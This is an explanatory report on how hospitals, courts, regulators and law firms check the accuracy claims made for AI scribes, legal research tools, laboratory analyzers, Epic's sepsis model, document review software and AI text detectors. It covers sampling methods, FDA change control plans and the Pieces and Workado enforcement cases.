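A lawyer with limited time needs to know where a tool tends to fail in order to decide which parts of a draft to check closely. Experience with one task may not help with another. Williams gives the example of a lawyer who has often used a tool to summarize short documents and then uses it to draft arguments from long ones. Without evidence about the new task, the lawyer must either check everything, which may use up the time the tool saved, or accept a risk of unknown size. Williams contrasts this with document review software, whose error rates lawyers can measure on samples. A signature or the sign-off step in an AI scribe certifies that a review took place but doesn't show that it was effective.

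The independent tests of legal products measure how often tools fail, but not which failures a lawyer would notice. Lawyers are most likely to miss omissions. A specialist may notice that a leading case is missing, so Williams goes slightly too far in arguing that reading an output can't reveal omissions even in principle. A New York judge has also identified failure to follow controlling appellate decisions as a major problem in AI-generated filings. But lawyers usually use research tools for questions outside their own knowledge, where they are least likely to notice a gap. Summaries are easier to check because software can compare them with a single source document, which legal research doesn't have. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) uses this approach to point reviewers to omissions and unsupported claims.

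Some rules also focus on the errors that are easiest to find. Part 161's model rule refers to "fabricated or fictitious cases, statutes, or other material". A Florida rule requires filers to verify that their authorities "exist and are accurately cited", according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). A brief could satisfy both rules if it accurately cited the ordinary 30-day appeal deadline but omitted the 60-day exception for federal agencies, though the lawyer would still have a general duty of competence.

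Another reply to Williams is that professionals remain accountable whatever the evidence. Clio argues that lawyers need to follow existing supervision rules, not new ones. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) adds that ethics guidance since 2024 has weakened the excuse that a lawyer did not know AI could invent cases. Accountability gives professionals a reason to check and injured clients someone to blame, but it doesn't help reviewers find errors that are hard to spot. Fabricated citations have kept increasing despite sanctions, but AI use has grown too, so the count can't show whether sanctions deter careless filing.

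Because reviewers catch some errors much more easily than others, a firm should apply the formula to each type separately. Suppose 100 AI research memos contain 4 fabrications, of which lawyers miss 5%; 10 misgrounded citations, of which they miss 40%; and 10 omissions, of which they miss 90%. About 13 errors reach clients, and nine of them are omissions. A vendor that eliminated every fabrication would reduce total errors by a sixth, but errors reaching clients by less than 2%. Halving the omissions instead would reduce errors reaching clients by about a third.

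## How hospitals verify laboratory tests and medical devices

A doctor who reads that a patient's potassium is 5.9 can't tell from the number whether the analyzer measured it correctly. So American hospital laboratories have to test each analyzer before they report any patient's result from it. This is the closest medicine comes to routinely checking a vendor's accuracy claim.

### What a laboratory must show

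Section 493.1253 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Establishment and verification of performance specifications*, sets the requirements for a laboratory introducing an unmodified test that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared or approved. The laboratory must show that it can match the manufacturer's figures for accuracy, precision and reportable range. It must also check that the manufacturer's normal values suit its own patients.

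*Verification of Performance Specifications*, a brochure from CMS, the federal agency that oversees laboratories, explains how a laboratory verifies a test. To check accuracy, staff run samples whose values they already know, or split samples between the new method and an established one. The test passes if the results fall within the manufacturer's stated limits. To check precision, several staff members measure the same samples on different days. To check the reportable range, they measure samples near the highest and lowest values the manufacturer claims. The laboratory may then report only results within the range it has verified.

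The manufacturer may supply the samples and the procedure, but the laboratory's own staff must take part and its director must approve the results. A laboratory with two analyzers of the same model has to verify both.

The rules let the laboratory's leadership choose the sample size. Guidelines from the Clinical and Laboratory Standards Institute, which many laboratories follow, suggest measuring a sample five times a day for five days to check precision, and testing 20 healthy people to check the normal range. The range passes if no more than two of the 20 results fall outside it. This check reliably detects only large errors. A normal range is meant to exclude 5% of healthy people, but one that excluded 20% would still pass about one time in five.

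A hospital learns more from testing an analyzer on 20 samples than from checking 20 notes written by an AI scribe, because each measurement shows how far off the analyzer is. If the analyzer reads 5% too high and its random error is about 3%, the average of 20 samples will almost always show the fault. Reviewers usually mark a note only as right or wrong, and 20 notes without an error are compatible with an error rate of up to 14%, so a hospital would learn very little about an AI scribe from a sample as small as the laboratory's.

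A laboratory that modifies a cleared test must establish its own performance figures instead of relying on the manufacturer's. The same applies to tests that a laboratory invents and tests whose manufacturer provides no specifications. The laboratory must also measure the smallest amount the test can detect and find out which other substances in a sample distort the result. The list of requirements in FindLaw's *Establishment and verification of performance specifications* ends with "any other performance characteristic required for test performance". Testing 120 healthy people is usually recommended to establish a normal range, compared with 20 to verify a manufacturer's range.

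By this logic, most AI scribes would need the more demanding check. A hospital can't verify a vendor's error rate unless the vendor has published the rate, how it defines an error and the unit it counts in. Otherwise, the hospital would have to establish the rate itself. It would have to repeat this after rewriting the scribe's templates or instructions, because such changes greatly altered the number of hallucinations in Tortus's experiments.

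The laboratory must keep checking a test after it goes into use. Staff regularly run control samples with known values and hold back patients' results if the controls come out wrong.

### What FDA review of diagnostic software proves

A laboratory's check can be short partly because the FDA has already examined the manufacturer's evidence. The agency also reviews software with a medical purpose, such as diagnosis or treatment, but the law exempts some kinds, so hospitals buy many programs it never reviews.

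The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes the test data the agency expects in submissions for AI devices. The data should represent the patients and settings the device is meant for. They should be independent of the data used to train and tune the model, and should generally come from several sites that supplied no training or tuning data. If clinicians decide what counts as the correct answer, the manufacturer should submit a protocol for how they decide. Tortus's study of its own scribe would not meet the independence expectation, because the company tuned and tested its instructions on mostly the same consultations.

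Many moderate-risk devices reach the market through the FDA's 510(k) procedure. The manufacturer must show that the new device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, known as the predicate. The two must have the same intended use, and technical differences must not raise different questions of safety or effectiveness.

Clearance is therefore evidence that a device is about as good as its predicate, and the predicate may not be very good. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, explains that the procedure lets a company rely more on the predicate's safety record and less on new clinical evidence. It cites metal-on-metal hip implants as a case where failing to appreciate the differences between versions had disastrous effects on patients.

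Small losses can also add up along a chain of predicates. Suppose a regulator accepted each new version of a detector if its sensitivity was no more than two percentage points below that of the previous version. After five new versions, sensitivity could fall from 90% to 80% even though each one passed. A hospital that checks each update to an AI scribe only against the previous version runs the same risk.

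Nor does clearance show that a device will work in a particular hospital, which is why laboratories have to verify even cleared tests.

### Updates within limits agreed in advance

Manufacturers want to retrain their AI models often, but a significant change to a device normally requires a new submission to the FDA. A predetermined change control plan lets the manufacturer get future changes authorized along with the original device. In the plan, the manufacturer lists the specific changes, explains how it will make and test each one, sets the pass marks, and assesses the risks. The FDA reissued its guidance on these plans in August 2025.

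The 2024 guidance includes a hypothetical example of software that sounds an alarm when an intensive care patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer wants to retrain the model to raise fewer false alarms. Under its plan, false alarms must fall significantly, and sensitivity must be no more than a fixed margin below the original device's. If the retrained model passes, the manufacturer can release it without a new submission but must update the labeling and tell users. If the model fails for a reason related to the planned change, the manufacturer must record the failure and not release the update.

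The manufacturer has to compare each update with both the original device and the latest version, which would expose the slow decline from 90% to 80%. It also can't change how it measures success. In another example, a company retrains its ventilator software as planned but has to use a different reference standard, meaning a different way of deciding which answers are correct. The company then has to make a new submission, even though the FDA had authorized the retraining. AI vendors can replace one automated grader with another between versions without any such requirement.

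The FDA also asks how the manufacturer will show users the version information when they review the device's output, and whether it has a plan for returning to an earlier version. Fox and colleagues could not get a version number for any of the three AI scribes they audited.

A scribe vendor could adopt such a plan voluntarily. The plan might allow an update only if hallucinations fall and the share of notes with a major omission rises by no more than a set margin, so that the vendor couldn't reduce one kind of error by increasing the other. The margin largely determines how many notes the vendor would need to check. If 10% of notes have a major omission and the new version is no worse, the vendor would need about 450 notes from each version for an 80% chance of ruling out a rise of more than five percentage points. Ruling out a rise of more than two points would take about 2,800 from each.

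### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment improves the chance of survival. Epic, which supplies electronic health records, built a model that scores each patient's risk every 15 minutes and can alert staff. Hundreds of American hospitals had installed it by 2021. But researchers at the University of Michigan's hospital system, quoted in Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight*, said no one had published an independent validation of the model, and they decided to do one.

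Epic had reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who does not, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The researchers examined 38,455 hospital stays from December 2018 to October 2019 and found an AUC of 0.63.

Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of those stays. At the alert threshold studied, the model flagged 6,971 stays, or 18%, and 843 of these involved sepsis, so it caught 33% of the cases. Flagging the same number of patients at random would have caught 18%. Staff would have had to evaluate about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. Most of the flagged patients with sepsis were already getting treatment. Only 183 had not received timely antibiotics, or one for every 38 patients flagged.

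The gap between the two AUCs came largely from the definition of sepsis. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Antibiotics were also among the model's inputs. A model can do well on such a test by detecting that a doctor already suspects sepsis, which doesn't help the doctor. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the federal government's and left out scores generated after a clinician had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong and that the two sides defined the onset of sepsis differently.

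Epic replied that the study had skipped the tuning a hospital should do before using the model and had picked a threshold that flagged too many patients, TechTarget reported. The threshold affects the number of false alarms, but it can't explain the low AUC, which is calculated across all thresholds. The point about tuning is fairer, but it also implies that Epic's published figure was a poor guide for any hospital that installed the model without tuning it.

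*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that independent tests of the first version of Epic's sepsis model found AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83, so Michigan's result was not an outlier. Some hospitals would have matched Epic's figures, but in at least one the model would have performed slightly worse than chance.

Epic released a rebuilt sepsis model in 2022. The new model uses the international consensus definition of sepsis, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* (2022). Epic also began recommending that hospitals train the model on their own data before using it, according to STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*.

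The new version of Epic's sepsis model is better than the old one. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 emergency visits and hospital stays at four health systems, each of which had first trained it on its own patients. The new version's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, while the old version's ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 at the same sites. Epic's own figures for the new version, 0.83 to 0.86, were close to the outside researchers' results.

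The table shows how much the new version's results still varied between sites. At each site, the researchers chose the alert threshold that caught 60% of the sepsis cases they analyzed. The last row is calculated from the row above it.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
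| Flagged patients who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the analysis | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |
| Share of all sepsis cases caught | 42% | 51% | 54% | 48% |

Michigan needed a threshold of 14 to catch 60% of the cases analyzed, so it would have caught fewer with Emory's threshold of 37. Epic advises ignoring scores from the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, so the researchers left out patients who became septic in that time. As with a language model that declines hard questions, accuracy on the remaining cases overstates how much the tool will catch.

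Staff have to handle four to eight alerts for each true one if they want to find patients who will develop sepsis at some point in their stay, and 21 to 35 if they want to find those who will develop it within 12 hours.

These results may also slightly overstate the model's performance. It was already sending live alerts, which could have prompted clinicians to order the cultures and antibiotics that the study used to identify sepsis. Wong and colleagues found no significant change in the rate of recorded sepsis after the new version's launch, so any overstatement was probably small. Measuring a scribe's errors by clinicians' edits has a similar problem, since the draft influences what the clinician believes happened.

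In August 2025, about three years after the overhaul, more than 100 organizations were still using the original model. A hospital that read the improved version's AUCs would therefore need to check which version it had.

### What carries over to generated text

Laboratory verification works well because a potassium sample has a known value, the analyzer produces a single number, and the method stays the same from week to week. The sepsis model also produces a single number, but experts disagree about what it should predict, and that disagreement was enough to produce the difference between 0.63 and 0.83. An AI-written note is harder to verify because it has no single correct version, contains dozens of statements, and may come from a different model next month.

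Several laboratory practices still apply to AI scribes. A hospital's own staff can set a pass mark, test a scribe on the hospital's own consultations, and repeat the test in each department, much as a laboratory verifies each analyzer. The rule about reportable range is perhaps the most useful and the least imitated. A laboratory that has verified a test only for mid-range values can't report extreme ones. Likewise, a hospital that has tested a scribe only on English consultations between two people could switch it off for visits with an interpreter until it has tested those too. Laboratories also check whether other substances interfere with a test, and a hospital can do something close to this by deliberately adding background speech or a talkative relative and seeing how the note changes.

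A laboratory can measure accuracy by subtracting the known value from the measured one, but a hospital needs a different method for an AI scribe, whose note can differ from a doctor's in every sentence and still be right. Clinicians can list the facts that any acceptable note must include, and mark as an error any statement that the recording doesn't support. The hospital then also has to check the graders' accuracy. At the pace of the clinicians in the VeriFact study, checking 60 facts in each of 100 chart summaries would take about 250 hours.

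Precision also needs a new definition. When Epic's chart summariser regenerated a summary, the meaning usually changed. No laboratory would accept an analyser whose repeat results agreed so rarely, but two different summaries of one patient can both be adequate. A fairer measure would be how often a required fact, such as an allergy, appears in one version and not in the other.

Generated text can also contain errors that nobody thought to test for. An analyzer may read too high or too low, and samples from the top, middle and bottom of its range will reveal most faults. An AI scribe can invent an examination or record a drug's name as the patient's, and no short list of cases covers all such errors. A hospital therefore has to keep sampling real notes after the initial test.

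Control samples work only partly for checking AI scribes. A hospital can keep 50 recorded consultations and rerun them through the scribe every month, or whenever the vendor announces an update. If an update raised the share of notes with an error from 5% to 15%, the number of flawed notes would rise from about two or three to seven or eight, which staff would probably notice. A rise from 5% to 8% would add only one or two, which chance could easily hide. A laboratory also has more control over timing, because it can withhold patients' results until a new method passes. A scribe's vendor may replace the model overnight, and the hospital might first notice the change in its notes.

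American laboratory rules don't currently cover any of this software. An advisory group's report, published by the CDC (2024), suggested considering whether the rules should cover companies whose software analyzes and interprets patients' laboratory data. Even with that change, the rules would not cover AI scribes that record what patients say about their symptoms.

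## How courts and lawyers validated document review software

*An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System* (Blair and Maron, 1985) found that search software used by two lawyers defending a large company in a lawsuit retrieved about 20% of the documents relevant to each question they asked. The lawyers had wanted at least 75% and were satisfied that the software had found that many.

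In American litigation, each side can demand relevant documents from the other during discovery. A lawyer must certify that the response follows a reasonable inquiry. A large case can involve millions of documents, and many lawyers now use technology-assisted review, in which people read a small part of the collection and software uses their decisions to classify the rest. Williams calls technology-assisted review the one narrow area of legal AI with robust evidence.

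### Recall and precision

As with citation checkers, recall is the share of relevant documents that a search finds, and precision is the share of its selections that are relevant. Reviewers can easily notice poor precision because they can read the irrelevant documents, but relevant documents that the search missed are as hard to notice as omissions from a medical note.

The lawyers in the study used STAIRS, an IBM program that searched the full text of just under 40,000 documents. They wrote 51 requests, and two paralegals turned these into keyword searches, revising each one until the lawyer confirmed in writing that the results were good enough. For 40 of the requests, Blair and Maron then drew random samples from parts of the database likely to contain documents the searches had missed. The lawyers judged these samples without knowing they weren't ordinary search results. Average precision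 was 79% and average recall 20%. The 20% is a maximum, because the researchers didn't look for missed documents in the rest of the database.

The searches failed mainly because people describe the same thing in different words. The lawyers wanted everything about an accident, but some documents called it an "incident" or a "difficulty", and the minutes of one meeting opened with a remark that everyone knew why they were there. When a search returned thousands of documents, the paralegals could shorten the list by requiring more words, but each added word could exclude relevant documents.

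The computer scientist Gerard Salton objected that the searchers could have found more relevant documents by accepting more irrelevant ones. He may be right, but they had little reason to try, because about four-fifths of the documents they received were relevant. The study covers only one lawsuit and one product. Earlier, more favorable tests of full-text search had used fewer than 800 documents, and Blair and Maron argue that recall falls as a collection grows.

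### Software against manual review

People often disagree about which documents are relevant, though many lawyers assumed that having people read every document was the safest method. Grossman and Cormack (2011), in *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient*, analyzed an earlier experiment in which two professional teams reviewed the same 5,000 documents from a corporate merger. Of the documents that at least one team marked relevant, both teams marked only 28%. The same review by one team had a recall of 77% when a senior lawyer's rulings settled the disagreements, but 49% when measured against the documents the company had originally handed over.

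The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, lets researchers compare search methods on shared collections. Its Legal Track began in 2006. *Overview of the TREC 2009 Legal Track* (Hedin, Tomlinson and colleagues, 2009) describes an exercise in which 11 teams searched more than half a million emails, plus attachments, from Enron, the collapsed energy company. The seven topics included document shredding and fantasy football. For each topic, a senior lawyer decided what counted as relevant, and teams could consult that lawyer for up to ten hours.

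To score the teams, the organizers grouped the documents by which teams had selected them and drew a random sample from each group. One group contained the documents that no team had selected, so the organizers could estimate recall. Law students and professional reviewers marked the samples. The teams could then appeal any decision, and the senior lawyer's ruling was final.

Grossman and Cormack used these results to compare software with people. They used the reviewers' first decisions, before any appeals, as a substitute for a manual review of the whole collection. They compared these decisions with five searches by two teams, the University of Waterloo and the company H5. The first row of the table gives the average for all the teams, which Keeling, Chhatwal and colleagues (2020) report in *Humans Against the Machines*.

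| | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| All 24 searches by the 11 teams | 41.4% | 51.3% |
| Five searches by Waterloo and H5 | 76.7% | 84.7% |
| Human reviewers on the same five topics | 59.3% | 31.7% |

The difference in precision between the five searches and the human reviewers was statistically significant, but the difference in recall was not. The two teams had read an average of only 1.9% of the collection for each topic. Some of the human reviewers' mistakes were obvious. On the shredding topic, a professional reviewer rejected an email whose writer planned to be "shredding 'till 11am". Grossman and Cormack examined documents that the reviewers had missed on two topics and judged that 65% of the misses were indefensible errors.

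Keeling and colleagues, who include a law firm partner and an in-house lawyer at AT&T, object that the comparison used only the two best teams. The other 19 searches had an average recall of 32% (calculated from their figures), well below the human reviewers' 59%. This comparison is rough, because some of the 19 covered other topics and one team deliberately put little effort into some of its searches. Keeling and colleagues also point out that people on the software teams corrected the software's mistakes. Waterloo's staff read every document they submitted, which probably explains much of their high precision.

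The appeals may also have favored the software teams, because the teams could argue their case to the senior lawyer and the reviewers could not. Grossman and Cormack reply that the teams failed to appeal some of the reviewers' mistakes, which made manual review look better than it was. Neither researcher was neutral, since Cormack belonged to the Waterloo team, which ran four of the five searches, and Grossman was the senior lawyer who ruled on the fifth.

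The study is good evidence that some systems, when experts use them, can at least match human reviewers with far less reading. It gives little support to technology-assisted review in general, because the other teams' software had the same label. Grossman and Cormack themselves write in *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) that the label doesn't establish that anyone has tested a method, and that people can still use a tested tool in an untested way.

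### What the courts accepted

In *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe* (2012), New York magistrate judge Andrew Peck became the first American judge to approve the use of such software in a published opinion. Citing the 2011 study, he wrote that the goal was higher recall and precision than another method would give, "at a cost proportionate to the 'value' of the case" (quoted in Grossman and Cormack, *Selected Court Citations*). This standard is lower than requiring the software to find every relevant document.

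Other judges avoided choosing a method. In *Kleen Products*, also from 2012, an Illinois judge held two days of hearings and 11 conferences on how the defendants should search their documents, then told the parties to agree on a method themselves.

In *Rio Tinto v. Vale* (2015), Peck wrote that it had become "black letter law" that courts will let a party use the software if it wants to, and that courts should not hold the software to a higher standard than keyword searches or manual review. Peck's two decisions allow a party to choose a method but do not certify any product, so a vendor can't cite either one as proof that its product is accurate. *Vetting and Validation of AI Enabled Tools* reports that, as of January 2021, no organization certified review tools or set standards for using them. ACEDS's *TAR Protocol Rules the Roost*, a 2018 trade article, says that many judges and parties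 were still unsure how to show that a review had found enough of the relevant documents.

### Sampling the discarded documents

The usual way to estimate what a review missed is to sample the documents it discarded. Suppose software selects 16,000 relevant documents and discards 80,000. A lawyer reads 1,500 of the discards, chosen at random, and finds 15 relevant ones, or 1%. That suggests the software missed about 800 relevant documents:

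recall = 16,000 / (16,000 + 800) = 95%

The sample might by chance contain a smaller share of relevant documents than the discards as a whole. If the true share is at the upper end of the 95% confidence interval, about 1.6% of the discards are relevant, so the software missed about 1,300 relevant documents and its recall is 92%.

The 1% means little without the number of relevant documents the software found. If it had found only 800, and 1% of the 80,000 documents it discarded were relevant, it would have missed another 800, and recall would be 50%. A vendor that advertises how few relevant documents remain among the discards should therefore also report how many the software found.

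The calculation also covers only the documents that reached the software. Lawyers often use keywords first to shrink the collection. If the keywords removed 30% of the relevant documents, software with 95% recall on the rest would leave an overall recall of 67%. Grossman and Cormack (2021) give an example in which keywords find 70% of the relevant documents, software keeps 80% of those and human reviewers keep 75% of the rest. Overall recall is then 42%, even though no stage loses more than 30% of the relevant documents it receives. An AI scribe can also lose information at successive stages between the recording and the note.

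The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois ordered a more thorough version of this check in *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation* (2018). The order requires random samples from three groups: 500 documents marked relevant in the review, 500 that a person read and rejected, and 2,000 that the software excluded unread. The sample sizes in this table come from the order, and the other numbers are invented to show the calculation.

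| | Documents | Sample | Relevant in sample | Estimated relevant documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked relevant | 20,000 | 500 | 450 | 18,000 |
| Rejected by a person | 10,000 | 500 | 25 | 500 |
| Excluded unread | 200,000 | 2,000 | 40 | 4,000 |

The review found 18,000 of an estimated 22,500 relevant documents, so its recall is 80%, with a margin of error of about four percentage points. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the unread documents, so the order requires the largest sample from them. The first sample shows that a tenth of the documents marked relevant were not relevant.

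An expert on the case reviews all 3,000 sampled documents in one mixed set, without knowing which pile each came from or how anyone had classified it. This keeps the expert from just agreeing with the earlier decision. The party that ran the review then gives its opponent the results for every sampled document, along with copies of any relevant, non-privileged documents the review missed.

The order describes a recall of 70% to 80% as consistent with an adequate review but doesn't make it a pass mark. The parties must also consider whether the missed documents are important or merely repeat what the review had already found. Recall counts a trivial email the same as one that could decide the case. Keeling and colleagues found that software did not reliably identify the key documents that lawyers later used in depositions or at trial.

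The order also applies to manual review, following the principle in *Rio Tinto* that software shouldn't face a stricter test than people do. Of the sampled documents, 2,500 come from the rejected pile. But the order assumes that the collection was complete after the parties applied their keywords, so the sampling wouldn't detect relevant documents that the keywords had removed. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia adopted a similarly worded protocol in *In re Peanut Farmers Antitrust Litigation* (2020).

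Grossman was the special master who signed the *Broiler Chicken* order with the judge. Three years later, Grossman and Cormack warned against relying on recall to decide whether a particular review is complete, partly because recall estimates are less precise than they look. Vendors often say that a sample of 2,400 documents has a margin of error of two percentage points, but that margin applies to the share of documents that are relevant, not to recall. If 1% of a collection is relevant, a random sample of 2,400 will contain about 24 relevant documents. If the software found 18 of them, the estimated recall is 75%, but the true figure could be from 53% to 90%.

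### Citators that disagree

Lawyers also rely on citators, which show whether later decisions have overruled or criticized a case. In *Evaluating Shepard's, KeyCite, and BCite for Case Validation Accuracy* (2018), the law librarian Paul Hellyer compared Shepard's (LexisNexis), KeyCite (Westlaw) and BCite (Bloomberg Law). He read citing decisions that at least one of the three had labelled as negative and checked the labels. Shepard's and KeyCite each missed or mislabelled about a third of the negative treatment, and BCite more than two thirds.

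A lawyer using only one citator would have seen no sign of what it had missed. Comparing rival products exposes some omissions without anyone reading every later decision. But Hellyer's sample couldn't include negative treatment that all three citators had missed, so the true miss rates were probably higher. Some of the mislabelling was less serious than a complete miss, since lawyers can disagree about how severely one court criticized another.

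The figures are old, and the vendors may have improved their products since. But the figures still give law firms a reason for caution when they check an AI tool's citations with a citator, because the citator can also be wrong. If the AI tool and the citator come from the same publisher, they may also have the same gaps.

### Applying the method to generated text

Williams argues that these methods don't carry over to generated text. Document review sorts a fixed set of documents, people can establish the right answers for a sample at reasonable cost, and the legal standard is a rate. A generated brief has none of these properties. In Williams's view it is a particular piece of writing, not a sample from a set of writings, so "statistical methods do not apply" and a lawyer can't infer anything about other outputs from a judgment about one.

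This goes too far if taken literally, because every email in a discovery collection is also a particular piece of writing. The statistics describe how often a review method makes mistakes across many emails, and a firm can measure a legal research assistant in the same way. Williams also calls for failure rates for each type of legal task, and measuring those requires sampling outputs.

Suppose a firm's lawyers put 4,000 questions to an AI research assistant in three months. The firm draws 200 answers at random from this closed set, and experienced lawyers find a serious error in 12, or 6%. The true rate for the three months is probably between 3% and 10%, or about 120 to 410 answers with a serious error. The firm can use this estimate to decide whether to keep the product. It can also repeat the exercise by practice area to see where lawyers should check most carefully.

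However, the estimate covers only past answers. A discovery collection doesn't change after the review, so a sample drawn at the end represents the same documents the party will hand over. An AI research assistant's next 4,000 answers may come from a different model and concern different questions.

Williams's objection is much stronger for omissions. The lawyers marking the 200 answers can check each citation, but they have no complete list of the authorities that each answer should have included. To estimate recall, they would have to research the questions again. They could reduce the work by choosing 50 questions, putting them to a second product and having a lawyer research them independently. The list would include every relevant authority that either product or the lawyer found. As in the studies by Blair and Maron and by Hellyer, true recall could be lower than the measured figure,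 because both products and the lawyer might miss the same case.

Chart summarisers are closer to document review, because the patient's record is a fixed set of documents. The seven-hospital audit did not determine whether Epic's summariser had missed anything important in the notes it didn't use. The auditors could have randomly sampled the unused notes and counted how many contained a fact that belonged in the summary. Clinicians would sometimes disagree about what belonged there, just as document reviewers disagree about which emails are relevant.

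None of this shows whether a particular answer is sound. If 6% of answers contain a serious error, a lawyer still doesn't know whether the one on the screen does. This uncertainty can be acceptable in discovery because the rules require a reasonable search, and a review that misses a fifth of the relevant documents may still meet that standard. But a judge won't excuse an invented case in a brief, even if 94% of the firm's other AI answers were sound.

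## What regulators and certifiers check

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software summarized patients' care for hospital staff, advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000. In September 2024 the Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, challenged that figure and reached a settlement that he called the first of its kind. The company made promises about disclosure, but nobody published a test of whether the figure was true.

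### The Pieces settlement

According to Healthcare Dive, Pieces also advertised a "critical hallucination rate" of less than 0.001%, which is the same limit written as a percentage. Paxton's office said the figures were "likely inaccurate" and might have deceived hospitals. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*, at least four major Texas hospitals used the product, and Pieces had generated more than 5.4 million summaries for its customers. If the rate was a share of summaries, fewer than 54 of those 5.4 million would have contained a critical hallucination.

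Pieces denied any wrongdoing and said it had stated its hallucination rate accurately. In Legal Newsline's *AI company disputes AG Paxton's press release over agreement* (2024), the company objected that the agreement doesn't mention the safety of its products and deals only with how it reported hallucination rates. It also said it had spent several years building its own system for classifying hallucinations in hospital summaries because no industry-wide one existed. That is a fair reason to create a scale, but it meant a hospital couldn't know what "severe" covered unless Pieces explained it.

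A spokesperson told Healthcare Dive that Pieces selected summaries at random and used a second AI system to check them against the medical record and flag any that might contain a severe hallucination. A physician then reviewed the flagged summaries, corrected them and commented on the changes. If physicians saw only flagged summaries, the count left out any severe hallucination the second system missed. If that system caught only one in ten severe hallucinations, the true rate could have been as high as 1 in 10,000, or about 540 of the 5.4 million summaries. Pieces could have estimated the share it missed by inserting 100 severe errors into real summaries and counting how many the system flagged.

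The settlement imposed no fine. If Pieces uses such figures in its marketing, it must disclose how it defines and calculates them, but it could avoid this duty by no longer advertising them. Pieces must also tell current and future customers about any known harmful uses of its products, inform its directors and employees of the order, and submit to monitoring. The order lasts five years, but Pieces can ask to end it after one.

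Texas based its case on an interview and "extensive" written documentation, according to Pieces. The attorney general's office did not answer Healthcare Dive's question about how it had investigated. A claimed rate below 1 in 100,000 is much easier to disprove than to support. A random sample of 3,000 summaries would have had a 95% chance of containing at least one severe hallucination if the true rate had been 1 in 1,000, but at most a 3% chance if Pieces's claim had been correct. A state could run a test of that size if it could get the patients' records and agree with the company on what counts as severe.

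Smarter Technologies has since bought Pieces and used its note-writing technology in a new product, according to Dallas Innovates' *Dallas' Smarter Technologies Acquires Irving-Based Pieces, Launches 'SmarterNotes' Clinical AI Solution*. Even a reliable retest of the 2024 software would be weak evidence about the new product.

### Evidence before the claim

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the main American law against deceptive advertising, expects a company to have evidence for a claim before making it. The agency can therefore act against an unsupported accuracy figure without proving it false.

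The FTC's clearest recent accuracy case is against Workado, which sold a tool for detecting AI-written text. *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025) alleges that the company claimed over 98% accuracy across all types of text, although it had trained or tuned the underlying model only for academic writing. The model was right about 53% of the time on other AI-written text. Customers mostly submitted marketing copy, so this is another example of the case-mix problem.

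In the FTC's announcement, an agency official said the product "did no better than a coin toss". That may be unfair to Workado. If the test used only AI-written text, as the analysis suggests, then 53% is the tool's sensitivity, and a fair comparison also depends on how often it wrongly flagged human writing. A detector that flagged 53% of AI-written texts and 1% of human ones would be much better than a coin toss, though still far short of the advertised 98%.

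The FTC unanimously approved its final order against Workado in August 2025 (Goodman and Metrey, 2025, *FTC Issues Final Order Against AI Developer Over False Accuracy Claims*). Workado may make claims about how well its detection products work only if the claims are not misleading and it already has "competent and reliable evidence" for them. According to the FTC's analysis, the evidence must be sufficient in quantity, quality and timeliness. Workado must keep the evidence, and the proposed order required it to post a description on its website within a day of making a claim. A later violation can cost up to $53,088.

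Those three requirements would exclude much of the current marketing for AI scribes. Twenty-five notes are too few to support a claim that the error rate fell from 10% to 5%. Results from an automated grader with an unknown rate of false alarms are poor-quality evidence, and a test of last year's model is not timely evidence for this year's product. But the order binds only Workado, and the FTC has not said how many notes a scribe vendor would need to check.

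Large exaggerations are much easier to expose than small ones. Twenty texts would be enough to tell 98% accuracy from 53% almost every time. If a vendor advertises an AI scribe that makes errors in 1% of notes and the true rate is 2%, detecting the difference would take roughly 1,000 notes, each checked by someone who can recognize an error.

The FTC has since narrowed its approach to AI. In December 2025 it set aside an earlier order against Rytr, an AI writing service, because the complaint had relied on what users might do with the tool. In July 2026 it proposed a policy statement that deals with hallucination more directly. In the statement, the agency accepts that AI makes mistakes and that a wrong output alone doesn't necessarily break the law, but a company may break it by misrepresenting how likely wrong outputs are (DiResta, 2026, *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation*).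 A company can correct customers' expectations by disclosing a product's limits, but not in fine print or terms of service.

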